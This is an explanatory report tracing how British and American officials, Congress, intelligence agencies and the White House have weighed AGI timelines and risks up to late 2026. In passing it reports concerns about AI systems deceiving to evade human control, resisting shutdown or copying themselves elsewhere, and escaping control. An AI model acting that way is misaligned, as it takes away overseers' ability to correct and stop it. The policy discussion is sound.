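Ministers became more willing to talk about timing after Labour won the July 2024 election. In 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said AGI could be within reach by the end of the parliament, in 2029. That falls within the five-to-ten-year window that laboratory staff had suggested to the Government Office for Science. Because Kyle gave a date, his statement is closer to a forecast than anything in Sunak's speech, but it is still hard to score because he gave no probability.

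Kyle also changed the purpose of the institute that Sunak had founded. In February 2025, days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, he renamed it the AI Security Institute. Sunak had wanted it to explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Kyle directed it towards crime and national security, including cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and away from bias and free speech. After the change, the institute continued to test how well models could act on their own and helped to write the 2026 scenarios, which is evidence against some observers' view that the new name marked a retreat from concern about advanced AI.

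By the autumn of 2026, ministers were trying to sound both alarmed and reassuring. In September, after the public warnings from laboratory staff, AI minister Kanishka Narayan called on countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). Three days later he complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and asked for a middle ground between that and "boomerism" (Politics Home, 2026, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*). The two remarks are compatible, because a government can prepare for a danger without expecting the worst.

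The prime minister, Andy Burnham, was blunter on 30 November. He told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and could soon improve itself "without human direction", as Self reported in *Burnham* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out the principle he wanted other countries to adopt, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham was asking for an international agreement to prevent loss of control, which Sunak had placed among the most unlikely cases three years earlier.

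Burnham had some evidence for the urgency. The AI Security Institute said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham also said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. This evidence supports the claim that safeguards are weak more directly than the claim that self-improving AI is close, about which he said only that it would come "soon". Burnham wants the G20, which includes the United States and China, to reach a deal in 2027. Both countries accepted gentler language about control at Bletchley.

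## How did AGI enter the US Congress?

Members of Congress first discussed AGI at length in 2023, mostly with the people who were trying to build it. Within three years the subject had moved from witness testimony into a defence act, and then into bills to ban superintelligence. Few of these texts became law, and almost none give a date for AGI's arrival.

### The hearings of 2023

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and asked for a federal agency to license the most capable models. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read a line from 2015 in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman talked about jobs in his reply. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who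 also testified, pointed out that Altman had still not told the senators his worst fear. Marcus expected AGI to replace a large share of human work eventually, but suggested it might take 50 years.

The subcommittee heard much shorter timelines on 25 July. Yoshua Bengio testified that researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but that he and others now thought it could arrive within a few years or decades. He was most worried about the shorter timelines, around five years, because they left little time to prepare. Dario Amodei warned of a more specific danger, that AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks within two or three years. Blumenthal, who had steered the discussion towards jobs in May, now spoke of possible human extinction. The Center for AI Safety had published its statement on extinction between the two hearings, so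 the testimony may not be the only reason for the change.

### A question the Senate did not answer

That autumn Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young held nine "AI Insight Forums" for their colleagues. One of the last was about "doomsday scenarios". The meetings were closed to reporters. Many participants published written statements, but it is impossible to tell from the public record which arguments influenced the senators.

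The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as a "roadmap" for AI policy. It mostly covered research funding and existing uses of AI, but a passage in the national security section dealt with AGI. The senators acknowledged that people disagreed about what AGI was and how anyone would know it had arrived. They encouraged the relevant committees to define AGI with experts' help, estimate how likely it was and how large the risks would be, and base a policy on the answers.

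This was a sensible order of work, but the senators set no deadline and did not assign the job to anyone in particular. No committee is known to have produced an estimate. The roadmap is at the second level on the scale of official commitment, where AGI is named as a possibility.

The House of Representatives did less. Its bipartisan task force on AI, led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, published a report with 89 recommendations in December 2024. The chapters covered subjects such as privacy, energy, healthcare and farming. None was about AGI, and the task force did not give a probability for it.

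### The call for a Manhattan Project

A month earlier, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) had made a much bolder recommendation, a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The proposal came first among the ten recommendations the commissioners considered most important, and all 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

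The commissioners asked Congress for two powers. One was broad authority and funding for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress usually provides money a year at a time, which is awkward for a company deciding whether to build a data centre that will take several years to pay for itself.

The other was a "DX rating" for items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem". This is the highest priority under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, and suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before lower-rated and ordinary commercial ones. It could let an AGI project get scarce chips or electrical equipment ahead of other buyers. But the commissioners did not specify which items, and if the rating covered most of an industry's orders, it would do little to determine which were filled first.

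The commission also left out a budget, a lead agency and a date. Reuters noted at the time that there was no specific investment strategy (Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). The commission's definition of AGI would also have caused trouble in such a programme, because it contained two different standards. A contractor could claim success for a system that matched people, years before building one that surpassed the sharpest minds at every task.

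Michael Kuiken, a commissioner who had been Schumer's national security adviser, proposed the idea and worked on it with two other commissioners, Cliff Sims and Jacob Helberg. Kuiken said at a hearing on the report that the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first, according to The Washington Times (2024). Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the US military.

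### Was China racing?

Garrison Lovely, the journalist who had criticised the commission's definition, looked for the evidence behind Helberg's claim. He found that the 793-page report mentioned AGI only where it recommended that the United States race to build it.

The technology chapter does show that the Chinese government wanted to lead the world in AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission described a 2017 plan to do so by 2030, heavy state spending on chips, and an "AI+" initiative to bring digital technology into traditional industries. But it judged that the United States was ahead in advanced chips, computing power and AI models. It cited an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Three American companies had 67% of the world's cloud computing market, while China's three largest had about 8%. China's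 ambitions don't show that its government had decided to build AGI, and being this far behind in computing power would have made a race difficult.

Lovely compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. He also found technical mistakes in the report, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", which was never a product. These mistakes suggest that few AI specialists had checked the text, but they have little bearing on whether AGI would matter strategically or whether China wanted it. Lovely's own evidence about Chinese intentions was also limited. He relied partly on the 2017 plan, which reveals little about what China's leaders privately wanted seven years later.

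The commission may have known more than it published, since it receives classified briefings and can put sensitive findings in a classified annex. But Kuiken's account makes it less likely that classified information was the reason for the recommendation. He said in an early 2025 interview with Axios that he had told his fellow commissioners to assume China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover it.

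This is a planning assumption, so it does not require proof that China is racing. It would justify closer monitoring and contingency plans, but publicly declaring a race is riskier because it could persuade China to start one. The assumption also does not support Helberg's statement, which was a claim of fact. In March 2026, however, one of the commission's own analysts wrote in *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) that the Chinese term often translated as AGI means broadly capable AI, and that China was seeking leadership more through widespread adoption than through a single breakthrough.

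Axios also asked about the danger of losing control of AGI. Kuiken agreed that there were risks along the way but said he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government. His answer did not address whether any owner could control AGI. Asked about regulation, the commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, said he would worry more if the United States were complacent while China surged ahead.

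### The Apollo alternative

Some critics accepted the goal but disputed the use of the Manhattan Project as a model. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that the United States should copy the Apollo programme instead. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat now at RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They estimated that each project cost about 0.4% of American GDP a year, or $100 billion in today's economy. The Manhattan Project was a secret military effort to build one weapon, while Apollo was a public, civilian programme that also trained students and produced technology for other uses.

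Their case depends on AGI being more like electricity or computing than a "wonder weapon". A wonder weapon might give the first country to have it a decisive advantage, which would make secrecy worth a great deal. Chessen and Martell thought AGI would be valuable in many fields, so the country that applied it most widely would benefit most. They wanted a programme to help small businesses adopt AI, fund technical approaches that companies neglect, research safety and expand energy production. Secrecy would hinder most of this work and make the public suspicious. They warned that nuclear power had lost public trust in the United States despite causing very few deaths there.

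They also doubted that the United States would win a Manhattan Project-style race. Training larger models takes enormous amounts of electricity, and China was expanding its power generation five times as fast as the United States.

The commissioners agreed with some of this. Kuiken told Axios that the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and cited Apollo as another example of the method. The recommendation gives the secretary of defence an important role but does not call for secrecy. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether being first matters more than using AGI widely, and nobody can settle that from the history of rockets and bombs. If AGI could quickly improve itself, a lead of a few months might be worth much more than it was with earlier technologies.

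In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, made a harsher objection, arguing that rivals would resist a US attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence and might sabotage the project. This objection applies to a project modeled on Apollo as well as one modeled on Manhattan, since a rival that fears the result has little reason to care whether a civilian agency is in charge.

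### What became of the recommendation

Congress did not create the programme. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) highlighted ten recommendations. None of the nine it published was for an AGI project. They included tighter controls on advanced chips and a national goal for quantum computing. The tenth, on competition with China in advanced technology, is in a classified annex. The White House launched the Genesis Mission in the same month as the report and also compared it to the Manhattan Project, but it applies AI to scientific research and is not a programme to acquire AGI.

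In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, Kuiken said the commissioners had been "way ahead of the curve". The host, Jordan Schneider, replied that private investors had done the job without the government. Schneider had a point, at least on spending. Luong cites an estimate that four American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, about three and a half times the yearly cost of a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

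But private spending does not give the government control. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop in which six professional forecasters and five policy experts estimated the chance that the US government would lead the project that builds the first AI system to make AI research ten times faster, assuming someone in the United States builds it by 2035. To count as leading, the government had to decide when training started and stopped, and acquire the finished model.

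On average, the participants put the chance of a government-led project at 34%, with an uncertainty range of 11% to 61%. They thought the most likely form was a consortium of laboratories under government leadership (14%), followed by a single private contractor (9%). Their estimates hardly changed after discussion, which suggests that they had little decisive evidence to share. Even if the chance is only 11%, Congress's inaction in 2025 does not rule out such a project.

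### RAND's five problems

On 25 March 2025 Mitre, the RAND vice president who asked for contingency plans, gave the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee a more detailed account of what AGI might do. He asked what the government would do if, in the next few years, a company announced a model that could produce the equivalent of a million top programmers on demand.

Mitre described five problems for national security. AGI might suddenly produce a decisive weapon, such as a cyber-attack so effective that the victim could not retaliate. It might gradually shift the balance of power as armed forces adopted it. It might guide people without expertise through making dangerous weapons. It might escape human control and act independently. The competition to build AGI might also lead to conflict.

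The first problem is the best argument for the commission's race, and the last is an argument against it. Mitre did not say which was more likely, and he used the phrase "next few years" to pose a hypothetical question, not to make a forecast. His testimony was therefore more useful for contingency planning than for deciding whether to start a crash programme.

Mike Rounds, one of the four senators behind the 2024 roadmap, chaired the subcommittee. The Washington Times (2025) reported that after a closed briefing with military officials that day, he called on the Pentagon to "rapidly harness the advances of AI technologies"; his first public response was therefore about adoption. Four months later he introduced the bill for an AGI steering committee. Mitre's testimony may have contributed, but Rounds had been hearing about AGI since the forums of 2023.

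### The House hears a date

Members of the House also heard about AGI in 2025, usually in hearings about China. At an Energy and Commerce Committee hearing in April on AI's electricity needs, Eric Schmidt warned that global power would shift if China reached superintelligence first. On 25 June Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that he expected "truly transformative technology" by the end of 2026. Witnesses had rarely given Congress such a specific date. That date is now close, but there is no agreed test for "transformative", so people looking at the same models could disagree about whether Clark was right.

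Some members of the select committee were as concerned about losing control of AGI as about China. Jill Tokuda asked whether a country could lose control of an AGI and leave the world to deal with it. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on an "AGI Safety Act" that would require AGI to follow human values and laws. The same witnesses often encouraged both the fear of losing control and the idea of a race with China.

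### From a bill to a defence act

Rounds's bill would have put the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in charge of the steering committee. Like most bills, it was unlikely to pass on its own. The annual defence act is one of the few bills that Congress passes every year, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold point out, and the act for fiscal 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Negotiators from the two chambers included the renamed AI Futures Steering Committee in the compromise text they released on 7 December 2025, and the act became law on 18 December.

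Congress gave the secretary of defence until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee. ARI, an advocacy group that supported the provision, writes in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that besides making policy, the committee's members must analyse timelines for AGI and adversaries' progress towards it.

Congress thus left the Pentagon to answer much of the question raised in the Senate's 2024 roadmap. The Pentagon has more technical staff and better intelligence than a congressional committee, but it will tend to see AGI as a military problem and may have less to say about jobs, concentrated economic power or accidents at private companies. The Pentagon committee's report is not due until 31 January 2027, so lawmakers have been writing bills without it.

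### Preparedness plans

In June 2026 Harrigan, a House Republican, proposed going further by adding an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to the defence act for fiscal 2027 (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer would run wargames on crises involving AGI and then write plans for responding to them, including how to coordinate with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters. Within a year, the officer would also have to plan how to incorporate the findings into the military's existing contingency plans. Mitre had asked for much the same thing 15 months earlier.

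Harrigan also included a definition of AGI, which Congress had left out of the 2025 act. AGI would mean systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains, including cyber-attacks, weapons science, persuasion and self-improvement. This standard is high but covers fewer kinds of work than "essentially all cognitive tasks", so a system could qualify while being poor at ordinary office jobs. The definition suits military planners, who need to know when a system becomes dangerous more than when it becomes fully general.

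The amendment would have the Pentagon study the commission's idea. It would assess the value of running its own centralised, highly secure project to develop AGI, including the project's size, chain of command and protection against Chinese spies. It would also consider whether the rules for nuclear secrets could help to keep dangerous AI systems out of adversaries' hands. An assessment is easier to defend than a commitment to race to build AGI, because it costs little and could conclude that the project is a bad idea. But Harrigan submitted the amendment to the House Rules Committee, which decides what reaches the floor, and many amendments do not get past it.

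### The superintelligence bills

The table compares the main proposals of 2025 and 2026. None gives a year for AGI, so the timing assumptions in the last column are inferred from what each proposal would require.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Implied timing |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds's AGI steering committee bill (July 2025) | Not passed separately; a revised version is in the defence act | Soon enough for senior officials to start work within months |
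| AI Futures Steering Committee (defence act for fiscal 2026) | Law | Possible, with analysis due by January 2027 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Not passed | Superintelligence possible within about seven years |
| Harrigan's preparedness amendment (June 2026) | Not known to have been adopted | A crisis possible soon enough to justify planning within a year |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not passed | No particular date needed |
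| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Not passed | Close enough to require a pause now |

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers would have to submit any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would look for dangers including loss of control. Within 360 days it would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with options for preventing or managing superintelligence that could include nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

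The bill's threshold would have covered some models already on sale. Luong puts the training compute of xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the threshold. But Alibaba's Qwen3-Max used about 1.5 × 10^25, well below it, and Luong notes that developers were finding ways to improve models without making them larger. A test based on training compute could therefore miss a dangerous model trained efficiently.

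The AI Kill Switch Act concerns the narrower problem of shutting systems down. Operators could need to shut down an ordinary system that malfunctions, so a legislator can support the Act without any view on AGI. A kill switch would be less useful against a system capable enough to resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere, which is the case that most worries people who expect superintelligence.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The precursor rule is meant to stop developers before they reach superintelligence, because a ban that applied only after that could come too late. The rule also makes the bill much broader, and the magazine *Reason*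 argued in November 2026 that it would criminalise AI systems already in use.

Casar has since described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. This ban would target the process that many forecasters expect to lead to superintelligence, but legislators would have to decide how much help from AI a human research team may use. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

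## What have US intelligence agencies judged about advanced AI?

Congress told the Pentagon's AI committee to analyse timelines for AGI and adversaries' progress towards it. The intelligence agencies would ordinarily do this kind of work, and they have published judgements about AI for years. They have described AGI as possible and warned that people might lose control of machines, but they have said little publicly about when either might happen.

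### A twenty-year view and a one-year view

The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts who work for the director of national intelligence, published its *Global Trends* reports every four years from 1997, each looking about two decades ahead. The council's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* describes the aim as helping readers prepare for "an array of possible futures" rather than offering a specific prediction. In the 2017 report, titled *Global Trends* but often called *Global Trends 2035*, Gregory Treverton, then the council's chairman, wrote that it did not represent the agencies' official, coordinated view. He left the year out of the title because it would convey "a false precision".

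The Annual Threat Assessment has more authority and a shorter range. Congress requires it by law, and the council prepares it with all the intelligence agencies. According to ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), it covers the most serious threats "primarily during the next year". (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies.)

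Many current forecasts put AGI between two and ten years away, a period that neither publication focuses on. Analysts who expected AGI in three years could reasonably leave it out of a one-year assessment, and a twenty-year report would cover it as one of dozens of trends.

### What "likely" means

American analysts use a fixed scale for probability, like their British counterparts. Under ODNI's analytic standards, "likely" and "probably" mean 55–80%, "very likely" means 80–95% and "almost certainly" means 95–99%. "Unlikely" means 20–45%, a wider range than on the British yardstick, and "very unlikely" means 5–20%. "Could" and "may" are not on the scale, so a statement that uses them cannot be scored.

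Analysts state their confidence separately from the probability. Confidence reflects the quality of their sources and reasoning, so it can be high even when the probability is neither high nor low. Someone who has examined a coin can be highly confident that the chance of heads is 50%. An analyst who called AGI by 2030 "unlikely" with low confidence would be warning a minister that one new piece of evidence could change the estimate a great deal.

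### AI in *Global Trends*

In January 2017 the National Intelligence Council wrote that without regulatory standards AI was likely to be "inherently dangerous to humans", even if it was "less capable than human intellect". It also wrote that existential risks from some applications of new technology "are real", and named AI as one of the main sources. But that same month JASON, the Pentagon's scientific advisers, called claims of an existential threat from AI "at best uninformed".

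The next edition, *Global Trends 2040*, which the National Intelligence Council released in April 2021, dealt with AGI directly. It defined AGI as a system that "may match or exceed a human being's understanding and learning capacity". A chart of AI's progress, spanning 1970 to 2060, carries the note "AGI emergence and capability are unclear". The report is at the second level on the scale of official commitment (named as a possibility).

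The council also listed "runaway AI" among threats that could damage life on a global scale, alongside engineered pandemics and nuclear war. It called such events low-probability and expensive to prepare for, but argued that planning could provide some resilience. "Low-probability" is not a term on the analysts' scale, so it could cover very different odds. A 20% chance over two decades would mean about 5% in any five years, just inside the band where Britain's risk register puts a pandemic from an unknown pathogen. A 1% chance over two decades would mean about 0.25% in five years.

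### How the expectations have fared

The table compares the council's expectations with what happened. Most of the outcomes come from evidence discussed earlier, but the one for language comes from Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026).

| Area | What the council expected | Where things stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Deepfakes and messages targeted with AI would inflame social tensions (2021) | The CIA had used AI to produce an intelligence report with no human involvement |
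| Coding | "Improved software for everyday tasks" by 2040 (2021) | The best models could complete software tasks that take people about a week |
| Science | AI would help to speed up materials research and tailor medical treatments (2021) | Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the proof |
| Jobs | Driving would be the most dramatic near-term example of displacement (2017); AI would disrupt the global labour force by 2040 (2021) | People still drove most taxis and trucks; hiring had slowed in exposed office jobs, but the cause was unproven |

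The council was right about the direction of change but said little about its speed. A forecast that something will happen "by 2040" is still correct if it happens in 2026, but a government that planned for 2040 would have been unprepared. The gap between the forecast and later progress is widest for language and coding. In 2021 the council's examples of what AI could do included spam filters, voice recognition and facial recognition, although OpenAI had introduced GPT-3 the year before. The council wrote about better software without discussing AI that writes software, which matters more for AGI because it could speed up AI research.

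The 2017 report's forecast on jobs is hard to score because it allowed for opposite outcomes. The main text said that automation and AI threatened "vast swaths of current jobs", including white-collar services. An annex cited a study in which machines could take over 45% of paid activities, then noted that past fears of widespread displacement had "proven unfounded". The two passages don't strictly conflict, since such fears could have been wrong in the past and still prove right in the future, but a reader could have cited the report for either view.

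The 2021 edition was more specific. According to Global Village Space's *The US’ predictions for 2040 are alarming*, it forecast that automation would eliminate 9% of existing jobs and transform about a third. These forecasts are useful because later analysts can check them, though it is much too early to do so.

### AI in the annual threat assessments

In January 2019 Dan Coats, then the director of national intelligence, told senators that adversaries would probably try to use deepfakes in influence campaigns against the United States. He also expected a global race to develop highly capable AI for particular applications, which is a forecast of better narrow AI, not AGI. The agencies published no assessment in 2020. In later assessments, AI mostly appeared alongside biotechnology and other emerging technologies.

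The 2024 assessment, the first that analysts wrote after the release of GPT-4, refers to generative AI by name. They thought governments were likely to use it over the next several years to repress critics abroad, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). CyberScoop quotes their warning that AI was moving "into its industrial age", which might lead to AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons. According to AIP, a physics organisation, the analysts also worried that companies and governments were struggling to shape norms for AI and biotechnology, and that China could turn a lead in technology into economic and then military superiority.

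In 2025 the analysts focused on China and Russia. They described China's national strategy to become the "most influential AI power by 2030" and Russia's use of AI against drones in Ukraine.

*ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) describes three broad categories in the assessment. One is technological challenges, a chapter that covers quantum computing and, under its own heading, AI. The agencies called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and wrote that its use in choosing targets in recent wars marked a significant shift in warfare. They called China the "most capable competitor". Lieutenant General Adams, who directs the Defense Intelligence Agency, also listed AI among technologies that were rapidly changing the nature of conflict.

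The agencies came closest to discussing AGI in testimony on 18 March by Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. Gabbard (2026) warned senators that it would be critical for humans to remain in control of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". But she did not mention AGI, and the word "may" leaves the probability open. The only date she attached to AI was 2030, China's target for leading the world in it, which doesn't show when the agencies expect any particular capability.

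AI's greater prominence in 2026 is also weaker evidence of a change in analysts' beliefs than it seems. Gabbard said the assessment followed the order of priorities in President Trump's National Security Strategy. Defense One noted that AI's role in disinformation and election interference, which several agency heads had discussed at the 2024 hearing, was hardly mentioned in 2026. Deepfakes had not become harder to make, but the administration had dismantled much of the government's work against disinformation, and officials' choice of which AI threats to discuss in public seems to have changed with it.

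### The cancelled edition of *Global Trends*

The next *Global Trends*, due in 2025, would have been the first edition since ChatGPT's release, and analysts had already drafted it. On 20 August Gabbard announced a reorganisation of her office, which ODNI (2025) called "ODNI 2.0". It abolished the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the council that wrote the reports. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) put the office's staff at nearly 2,000 when Gabbard took over in February and about 1,300 after the changes.

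ODNI's *Fact Sheet* said the draft violated professional standards of analysis and promoted a political agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". Former officials gave the *New York Times* a different explanation, that the draft's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. In QOSHE's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, former intelligence officer Paul Pillar accused Gabbard of killing a finished draft and laying off the people who wrote it.

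ODNI has not published the draft, so outsiders can't judge whether the analysis was bad. Conflicting with a president's priorities would not make it bad, since the agencies' own standards require analysts to be independent of political considerations. Nothing in either account suggests that AI was the reason for the cancellation. But the United States lost its main public, official attempt to look 20 years ahead just as forecasts of AGI were changing quickly. Britain's Government Office for Science, by contrast, updated its AI scenarios in 2026.

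ODNI also told IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, to work on "near-term gaps" instead of long-term concepts that might prove irrelevant. IARPA had earlier paid for the forecasting tournaments behind Philip Tetlock's research on "superforecasters", people who are unusually good at predicting world events. Such research takes years to show results, and an agency would need it to find out whether its own AI forecasts were any good.

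### Why AGI is hard for intelligence agencies to forecast

US intelligence agencies exist mainly to learn about foreigners, and American law restricts what they may collect on American people and companies. This suited the nuclear age, when the most important unknowns were in Soviet laboratories. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold many of the most important facts about AGI, such as how capable their unreleased models are and how much AI is speeding up their research. The agencies can ask the companies for this information, but so can other parts of government. Even the Biden administration's national security memorandum of October 2024, which made AI an intelligence priority, focused the agencies' collection on foreign threats to the American AI industry.

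Gabbard's testimony suggests that the agencies may depend heavily on companies for information. Her one example of AI in a cyber-attack was an extortion campaign in August 2025 against governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. Defense One described it as run from China, but Gabbard's written statement does not name a country. The details closely match a case Anthropic made public that month, in which a criminal used the company's Claude Code tool against at least 17 organisations. If it was the same case, Anthropic's report had been public for seven months when Gabbard testified to senators.

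Information about China is also incomplete. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China operates models that are not publicly available, so its gap with the United States may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. Perez was describing what outsiders can see. The agencies may know more from intercepted messages or human sources, and they are better equipped to learn about China's models than to solve other parts of the problem. But if the leading models are American, good intelligence on China mostly shows how quickly China is following.

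Treverton wrote in 2017 that secrets were "not of much help" in looking beyond a year or two. For longer forecasts, his team consulted more than 2,500 people in over 35 countries. AGI is a partial exception, because knowledge of unreleased models could help a good deal in predicting the next two years, but companies hold most of those secrets. For anything later, the agencies have to rely on the same researchers, trends and surveys as everyone else. They may also have fewer specialists than the companies, which can pay several times a government salary and do not make applicants wait months for a security clearance.

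The agencies are adopting AI quickly, but that doesn't show what they expect future models to be able to do. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency would build "AI co-workers" into all its analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor. That prediction is more specific than any about AI in Gabbard's testimony, but it concerns software the agency plans to install and could prove right even if AGI were decades away.

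Secrecy also limits outside scrutiny of the agencies' forecasts. In its foreword to the 2026 assessment, the council offers policymakers more information "in a classified setting". There may be a classified estimate of when AGI will arrive, with probabilities and dates. If so, officials can act on it, but outsiders cannot check whether the agencies have been too early, too late or too vague.

The agencies publish precise long-range forecasts on other subjects. Gabbard told senators that the number of missiles able to threaten the United States would rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. An equivalent forecast for AI might give the probability that a Chinese company will match the best American model by a given date, or that AI will do most AI research by 2030. Either would reveal less about secret sources than a count of foreign missiles.

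Congress has shown more interest in how the agencies use AI. In an intelligence bill of May 2026, the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) included a review of AI's role in choosing military targets, clear labels on AI outputs used for targeting, and research on whether AI could cause a conflict to escalate by accident.

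## Why did the White House turn from AI safety to winning a race?

US intelligence agencies have given no public date for AGI, but in March 2025 Ben Buchanan, who had recently left his post as White House special adviser on AI, said he expected something close to it within about four years. The Biden administration had prepared with reporting rules and model testing. The Trump administration dropped the rules, kept much of the testing and presented AI as a contest with China. In 2026 it moved partway back toward the Biden approach, after new models proved unusually good at breaking into computer systems.

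### Reporting rules under Biden

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order set out eight principles, with safety and security first. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Companies had to report their training plans, protections against model theft and safety test results for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

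Owners of very large computing clusters, those capable of 10^20 operations a second, also had to report them. Running at its full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size could train a reportable model in 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. At 40% of that speed, which is closer to what developers achieve, it would take about a month.

Biden aimed these rules at models that did not yet exist. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Analysts think xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass it, in February 2025, a month after the order lapsed. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finished it.

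Biden's order does not mention AGI, but its definition of a dangerous model included models that might evade human control through deception, as well as those that might help with cyber-attacks or weapons of mass destruction. A company therefore had to consider loss of control even if it thought AGI was far off.

Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 came closer to addressing artificial general intelligence. In it, he told the AI Safety Institute to test at least two frontier models before release, if their developers agreed. Testers were to examine, among other things, whether a model could automate the development of other dangerous models. Presenting the memorandum, national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the government had to prepare for the whole range of ways AI might develop by 2027, 2030 and beyond, which was a planning assumption rather than a forecast.

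### What Buchanan expected

Buchanan gave his account to Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*, which published it under the headline "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Buchanan disliked the term AGI, though, and was not sure that a system able to do almost any cognitive task would arrive within four years. But he expected something like it, with remarkable breadth and better than people in some fields, probably during Trump's term.

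Buchanan gave no probability, and he was speaking after he had left office, when it is easy to claim foresight. But his account was not entirely flattering, because he had little to offer when Klein asked what the administration had planned for workers if it really expected such systems. One adviser's testimony is also weak evidence of what Biden or his cabinet believed.

Buchanan thought safety and speed were compatible. He compared AI to the railways, which expanded faster once better brakes and signals made them safer. His colleagues also wanted to beat China. In his farewell address, Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in developing AI. People in the White House were therefore already thinking of AI as a race when Trump arrived.

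### The turn of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The next day he announced a huge data-centre project at the White House with Sam Altman, who spoke of building AGI in the United States. On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made "global AI dominance" the aim of policy (Federal Register, 2025).

In February Vice President Vance opened his speech at the Paris summit by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In June the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

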